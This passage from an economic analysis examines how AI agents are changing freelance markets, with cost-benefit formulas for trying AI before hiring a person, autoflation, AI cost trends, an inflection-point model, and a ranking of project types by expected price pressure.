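Responsibility for mistakes is another obstacle to automation. If a freelancer's translation of a safety manual contains an error, the client can ask her to correct it, refuse to release the money in escrow, leave a bad review or, in serious cases, might sue. If an agent makes the error, the person who ordered the work usually has to answer for it. An employee at a large company may therefore be willing to pay a freelancer $200 to share the blame.

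Rules slow adoption too. A company may forbid its staff to upload customers' data to an AI service, or a client's own customers may insist on human work. A client who runs an agent herself also gives up the escrow, reviews and help with disputes that marketplaces such as Upwork provide when she hires a freelancer.

Habit could also slow adoption. Many clients already have a designer who knows their taste and answers messages, and they may not consider alternatives until she raises her prices or becomes unavailable. They might keep hiring her for years after an agent could do the work.

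#### Why freelance buyers may move faster than employers

A freelance client can switch to an AI agent more easily than an employer can. An employer who wants to replace a member of staff with an agent has to automate most of the job, reorganize the rest and perhaps pay severance. A client can try an agent on one small job, such as a logo, and go back to a person for the next, without having to give the freelancer notice or explain the decision to anyone.

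Freelance work is also easier to hand over to an agent, because a client who hires through a marketplace has already separated the project from her other work and written a brief for it. Companies have to do the same for an employee's work before an agent can take it over, which may be why the firms in Anthropic's interviews cut contractors more readily than staff.

Individuals and small firms can start using generative AI without a budget. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the annual benefit to American consumers rose from $112 billion to $172 billion by early 2026, and notes that most of the tools are free or nearly free. A small business owner can therefore try one immediately, while a large company's purchasing and legal departments may need months to approve it.

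Employers have also begun to adjust, mainly through hiring. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll data, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year since ChatGPT's release in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it has grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has still grown by 1.1 percent a year. Other researchers dispute how much of this is due to AI. The pattern resembles the freelance market in that employers can choose not to hire a beginner almost as easily as clients can choose not to post a job.

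Clients who rarely hire freelancers have little reason to learn to use an agent well or to pay for professional software. A café owner, for example, may order one logo in ten years. A company that needs 500 product pictures a month can spend a week setting up an agent and recover the cost quickly. The first clients to stop using freelancers may therefore be people with tiny jobs who are happy with a free chatbot, and large regular buyers who can afford a proper set-up.

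AI agents can change the freelance market even if clients don't use them. One forecaster on Metaculus expects slow adoption to delay the effects on employment, but adds that heavy users of AI could put competitive pressure on everyone else and force a faster adjustment. On a freelance platform, a heavy user might be a designer who uses an agent for part of her work, which her clients may never know, and so finishes projects in half the time and bids below her rivals.

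## Which project types face price pressure first

Freelancers who use AI can underbid those who don't, so prices can fall first on projects other than the ones agents do best. Which prices fall first also depends on who uses the AI, how easily they can check its work, and how many more projects clients order when the price drops.

### How AI lowers prices

AI puts pressure on freelance prices most directly when clients use it to do the job themselves. When a restaurant owner translates her menu with a chatbot, that one lost job doesn't change anyone's price. But the translators who used to get such jobs now bid for the remaining ones, and some will ask for less. The next restaurant owner also has a reason to refuse a high quote, since she could use a chatbot too.

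A company can also sell an agent, such as Manus, in competition with freelancers. When demand rises, the company can run more copies of its agent instead of turning work away or raising its price, as a busy designer would. If several companies sell similar agents, competition should push their prices toward the cost of computing.

Freelancers can lower prices themselves. Suppose a designer charges $200 for a job that takes eight hours, and AI cuts the time to five. At the same price, her hourly earnings rise from $25 to $40. She could charge as little as $125 and still earn $25 an hour. The first designers to use AI can keep charging $200, but once many use it, some will bid $180 or $150 to win more jobs.

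AI also lets newcomers enter a field. Someone with only passable English can now offer polished advertising copy, and more bidders push the price down even if nobody works faster. Newcomers lack reviews, which somewhat protects established freelancers, though perhaps less than before.

Lower prices also attract clients who couldn't afford the work before. If the designer's job takes five hours instead of eight, clients have to order 60 percent more jobs to keep the same designers busy. That would protect their incomes at $25 an hour, but each job would still cost $125 instead of $200, and the price would recover only if designers became scarce.

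### When it pays to try AI first

The earlier example of a client deciding whether to try an agent on a $200 project leads to a general rule. Let c be the cost of running the AI, k the cost of checking, H the freelancer's price and s the AI's chance of success. Trying AI first saves money on average if

s > (c + k) / H

Suppose an AI agent's run costs $50, the default budget on the Remote Labor Index, and the client spends 20 minutes checking the result, which adds $20 at $60 an hour. For a simple job in a chat window, the only cost might be five minutes of the client's time, or $5.

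| Freelancer's price | AI | Running and checking | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Agent | $70 | Never pays |
| $200 (median project on the index) | Agent | $70 | 35% |
| $632.60 (average project on the index) | Agent | $70 | 11% |
| $50 | Chat window | $5 | 10% |

Whether a model is worth trying on a project depends heavily on its budget. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If the model used all of it, it would need a success rate of 27 percent to be worth trying on the average project and 85 percent on the median project. Fable 5 passed 15.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, with a $50 budget, passed 8.3 percent, which was also too low for the average project. Fable 5.2 passed 41.3 percent in November, enough for the average project with either budget and for the median project with the smaller one. These comparisons assume that a model passes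 cheap and expensive projects equally often. Many runs also cost less than the budget, which would lower the success rate needed.

The rule also gives the price below which a client would hire a freelancer without trying AI first. If trying AI costs $70 and succeeds 41.3 percent of the time, the freelancer would have to charge less than about $169. At an 80 percent success rate, the limit drops to about $88. For a short text that a chatbot gets right half the time, the limit is $10, and few professionals can work for that. Freelancers who sell such texts are more likely to lose the job than to match the price.

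### Why small jobs fell first

Upwork blamed AI for reduced client activity on contracts of $500 or less, even though the rule seems to favour using AI on expensive projects. Price is only one part of the rule. AI tends to succeed more often on small jobs, where its work also tends to be easier to check and its mistakes less harmful.

A chatbot that writes an acceptable product description four times in five saves the client an average of $35 on a $50 job, after $5 for checking (0.8 × $50 − $5). The best agent of October 2025 succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time, so on a $632.60 project it would have saved the client an average of $16 in fees, less than the cost of checking its work.

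The projects that agents passed in 2025 were also relatively cheap. Based on the values Mazeika and colleagues report, each agent's passed projects averaged between $105 and $295. These averages are well below the average for all projects but near the median, so the agents were mostly missing the very large commissions. Each agent passed only two to six projects, so some of these misses may be due to chance.

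Checking a product description takes a minute, but if the client has to pay an architect $150 to check a floor plan, the success rate an AI agent needs on the $632.60 project rises from 11 to 32 percent.

Mistakes that the client doesn't notice make the gap larger. Suppose using AI adds a probability u of such a mistake, which costs her D before she hires a freelancer after all. The rule becomes

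s > (c + k + u × D) / H

If costs are the original $70, a 5 percent chance of a $5,000 mistake raises the success rate needed for the $632.60 project to 51 percent. The simpler rule is good enough for a menu, where a typo costs almost nothing.

Price pressure that starts with small projects could still reach large ones. At a success rate of 80 percent, trying an agent on the $632.60 project would save about $436 on average, compared with $35 on the product description. The larger saving would give clients much more reason to learn how to use agents well.

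### Autoflation

Autoflation, the measure of possible savings that Mazeika and colleagues report alongside the automation rate, has a simple formula:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

H is the freelancer's price for a project and A is the cost of the cheapest AI deliverable that passes. If no AI passes, A is infinite and the freelancer's price counts. Here is an invented example with three projects:

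| Project | Freelancer | Cheapest acceptable AI version | Cheapest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple logo | $50 | $70 | $50 |
| List of shops collected from websites | $250 | $20 | $20 |
| Floor plan | $700 | None | $700 |
| Total | $1,000 | | $770 |

Autoflation is 23 percent, although AI can do two of the three projects. The logo adds nothing to that figure because the AI version costs more than hiring the designer.

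A client would save the full 23 percent only if she knew in advance which method to use. If she tried AI on everything, she would spend $90 on the two successful runs, perhaps $50 on the failed floor plan, $60 on checking and $700 on the architect. Her total would be $900, a saving of 10 percent.

When Mazeika and colleagues published the index, autoflation was at most 4.6 percent, because all the agents together had passed projects worth no more than $6,626 out of $143,991. For Fable 5.2 alone, a rough estimate is 16 to 38 percent. The upper figure assumes that the projects it passed had the average price and cost $50 each to produce. The lower figure assumes that they had an average price of $295, the highest for any agent in 2025.

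Autoflation measures what a buyer could save, which may differ from what happens to freelancers' prices. It stays the same if freelancers start to underbid each other, and it rises when an agent passes a new project cheaply, even if no client uses that agent. It also can't fall as researchers test more agents, because it uses the cheapest pass recorded for each project, so one lucky or wrongly graded pass can raise it permanently.

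### Is AI getting cheaper per task?

Developers charge for AI by the token, a small piece of text. The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many, the task costs 50 percent more.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and software repair. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. Software repair is the closest of the three to freelance work, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, and its margin of error includes no fall in cost.

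Over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and used more tokens. Spending on the Remote Labor Index rose too, from at most $30 per project in 2025 to a budget of $150 for the best model in July 2026.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest model and settings that reach a given level of performance.

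In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the economist Louis Zhu found a much slower decline, using the list prices of a wide range of models, adjusted for their capability. The adjusted price per token fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 percent. It didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

Zhu couldn't establish whether the price per completed task rose or fell, and withdrew the result in an earlier version of the paper. Each model's token count per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so the data can't show how it changed. The study also covers only text and code, so it can't show how the cost of video or 3D models is changing.

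AI can be cheap compared with people even if its cost per task is rising. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that the best models cost about 3 percent as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time. That share hasn't risen, because the models that cost more also complete longer tasks. The share would be higher for freelancers who charge less. If an engineer charges $100 an hour, five hours of work costs $500, and 3 percent of that is $15. A freelancer at $20 an hour would charge $100 for the same five hours, so $15 would be 15 percent of the price.

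If the cost of today's $50 run fell five- to tenfold, a client happy with the same quality would pay $5 to $10 for the run, plus the same $20 for checking. A $50 job, which isn't worth giving to an agent today at any success rate, would then be worth it at a success rate of 50 to 60 percent. Checking would make up at least two-thirds of the cost, so further price cuts would matter less to clients than work they could trust without checking.

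### A model in which AI first helps freelancers and then replaces them

In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) argue that AI can help freelancers until its ability reaches a certain level, which they call the inflection point, and can hurt them beyond it.

In their model, n freelancers sell the same service and AI can do a share a of the tasks in each job. A job that costs a freelancer c in time and effort without AI costs her (1 − a)c with it. The price depends on the total number of jobs, Q:

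p = S(a) − b × Q

S(a) stands for the strength of demand. It falls as AI improves because more clients do the work themselves, slowly at first and then faster. If each freelancer chooses the number of jobs that earns her the most, given what the others do, she takes on

q = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / (b(n + 1))

Better AI lowers a freelancer's costs but also weakens demand for her work. At first the cost saving is larger, so she does more jobs and makes more profit. At the inflection point, the cost saving from the next small improvement in AI exactly offsets the weaker demand. Beyond that point, further improvements reduce both the number of jobs she does and her profit.

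The price in this model is (S(a) + n(1 − a)c) / (n + 1), which falls from the start because both parts of the numerator get smaller as AI improves. A simple example has three freelancers, b = 1, a cost of $40 per job without AI, and S(a) = 100 − 40a²:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Price per job | Jobs per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $55.00 | 15 | $225 |
| Half (the inflection point) | $37.50 | 17.5 | $306 |
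| All | $15.00 | 15 | $225 |

Freelancers can therefore face price pressure while they are still gaining from AI. The model also keeps the number of freelancers fixed at three. If newcomers raised that number to nine by the time AI could do half the tasks, the price would be $27 and each freelancer would make $49, far less than each of the original three made without AI.

#### Translation and web development

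Qiao and colleagues compared freelancers on a large platform before and after ChatGPT's release, using data from May 2022 to October 2023. The comparison group worked in construction design, which the researchers expected ChatGPT to affect very little.

Translators' jobs fell 9.0 percent and their earnings 29.7 percent relative to that group. Web developers' jobs rose 6.4 percent and their earnings 66.5 percent. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT had passed the inflection point for translation but not for web development. When the researchers allowed each field its own trend over time, the changes in jobs shrank but kept the same direction.

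The earnings figures seem far too large given how little the number of jobs changed. As in Hui and colleagues' study, the many months without work distort the percentages, so these figures are poor evidence of how pay per job changed.

The comparison group, construction design, may also have exaggerated the gains. Of the 13 fields studied, 10 grew relative to it, and photography grew the most, by 24 percent. ChatGPT can't take photographs, so a slump in construction design more likely explains much of that gain. Such a slump would make web development look better than it was and hide part of the loss in translation. Demirci and colleagues used a different comparison group and found a fall in software and web posts.

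Qiao and colleagues tested the model again using the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. If the model is right, fields that lost work to the first version of ChatGPT shouldn't gain from a better one, and none did. But only three fields had lost work: translation, writing, and language tutoring and interpretation. If the second effect were equally likely to go either way, all three would decline again one time in eight. Another four fields switched from gains to losses after GPT-4, but two losses were weak and the other two were indistinguishable from zero.

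#### What happened later

Translation and writing have continued to lose work on Upwork and in Poland, as the model predicts, although neither set of figures has a comparison group.

Programming contracts in Poland have grown rapidly, even though AI writes much better code than it did in 2023 and web development should therefore have moved toward or past its inflection point. Laid-off programmers may account for part of the growth, but clients also order things they didn't before, such as chatbots and repairs to AI-written code. The model leaves out these new orders because it assumes AI can only weaken demand.

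*Generative AI and creative production on Upwork* finds more contracts but lower earnings per contract, which looks like the phase before the inflection point. The jobs may also have become smaller, so this finding only weakly supports the model's prediction about prices.

The model is hard to disprove, because its supporters can say that any growing field hasn't reached its inflection point and any shrinking field has passed it. A lasting recovery in translation while AI kept improving would be strong evidence against it. Freelancers can still use it as a warning that more work today doesn't mean the next AI system will bring more.

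### A ranking of project types

The ranking below is a judgment about how soon clients are likely to pay less for the same work. Most studies count jobs rather than track the price of identical projects, so the evidence on prices is mostly indirect.

Copywriting faces price pressure first because AI was already good at it in 2025 and any client can check a text by reading it. Qiao and colleagues found that the number of filled jobs in professional and business writing fell 24 percent relative to construction design. Confidence in this ranking is high for short, standard texts and lower for work that depends on interviews or the writer's reputation. If pay rose for texts of the same length and kind, copywriting would rank lower.

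Translation is a close second. Price pressure on everyday texts is almost as certain, but a client who can't read Japanese can't judge a Japanese translation. Certified legal and medical translations rank lower because mistakes can have serious consequences. A reliable automatic check of translations would move the whole category to the top.

Simple graphics, such as logos and social media advertisements, rank third, with medium confidence. Agents could already make some acceptable ones in 2025, and clients can judge them quickly. Americans identified pictures from image generators released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time, down from 71 percent for early Midjourney models, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That test measures whether a picture looks real, not whether a logo suits a business. The main reason for doubt is that logo designers were still finding plenty of work on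 Upwork in late 2025. Falling budgets for new logos would increase confidence in this ranking, while rising hourly pay for designers would lower the category's rank.

Data collection ranks fourth, also with medium confidence. Agents have been good at it since 2025, and a client can check the work by looking at a sample of rows. But agents did badly at administrative support in UpBench, where they couldn't search the web. Rerunning the test with web access would help show whether that was the reason. If more websites blocked agents, data collection would rank lower.

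Audio editing ranks fifth, with low confidence. Agents could already do some simple editing in 2025, and clients can hear whether the result is good. There is little evidence that freelancers have lost this work, partly because economists used audio as a comparison group. A clear fall in job posts or fees for simple editing would move it up the ranking. Music transcription belongs lower, since the models tested in July 2026 still couldn't do it.

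Web code ranks sixth, but confidence is low because the category is so mixed. A small repair that the client can test in a minute belongs near the top. A complete online shop belongs lower, because it can appear to work and still have a security hole that the client won't find. Programmers who use AI are likely to push prices down before clients replace programmers with agents. So far, growing demand has given programmers more work. If contracts stopped growing while agents kept improving, web code would move up several places.

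Video ranks seventh, with low confidence. Fable 5's animated advertisement was not good enough in July 2026, and demand for video has been growing. The price per finished minute could still fall early, because editors who use AI can produce more. Video would rank higher if it turned out that Fable 5.2 had passed many of the index's animation projects.

CAD (computer-aided design) and architecture rank eighth, with medium confidence. Fable 5's ring and apartment designs both failed, checking such work takes expertise, and mistakes can be expensive. Simple 3D models for display face price pressure sooner than plans for a builder, and job posts for 3D modelling already fell after the first image generators appeared. The category would move up the ranking if agents learned to inspect their own 3D models, or if architects began to quote lower prices because agents did their drawings.

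Client-facing work, such as project management, coaching and tutoring, comes last in this ranking. Tests of agents mostly leave it out, and confidence in its placement is low because these jobs have little in common. In Qiao and colleagues' data, jobs in project management rose 11 percent relative to construction design, while jobs in language tutoring and interpretation fell 7 percent. Language tutoring probably belongs in the middle of the ranking because people can practise a language with a chatbot. Tests in which agents worked with real clients for several weeks would show whether other client-facing work should move up too.

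The dollar figures in the table are Qiao and colleagues' average job prices for 2022 and 2023. The other price levels are rough estimates.

| Rank | Project type | Test results | Market evidence | Checking by the client | Typical price | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copywriting | Strong on short texts, weaker on strict instructions | Fewer jobs in nearly every source | Easy | Low | High |
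| 2 | Translation | Few direct tests | Fewer jobs in nearly every source | Hard without knowing the language | $320 | High for everyday texts |
| 3 | Simple graphics | Among the first passes in 2025 | Mixed, with recent growth | Easy | Low | Medium |
| 4 | Data collection | Good when the agent can search the web | Limited | Fairly easy by sampling | Low | Medium |
| 5 | Audio editing | Good at simple editing, poor at transcribing music | Very little | Easy | Low to medium | Low |
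| 6 | Web code | Strong and improving | Contradictory | Easy for small repairs, hard for whole systems | $2,226 | Low |
| 7 | Video | Improving, but difficult animation still failed in July 2026 | Growing demand | Fairly easy | Medium to high | Low |
| 8 | CAD and architecture | Published examples failed in July 2026 | Little sign of lost work, except in 3D modelling | Hard | $705 for construction design | Medium |
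| 9 | Client-facing work | Mostly untested | Project management up, language tutoring down | Hard to judge in advance | Often hourly | Low |
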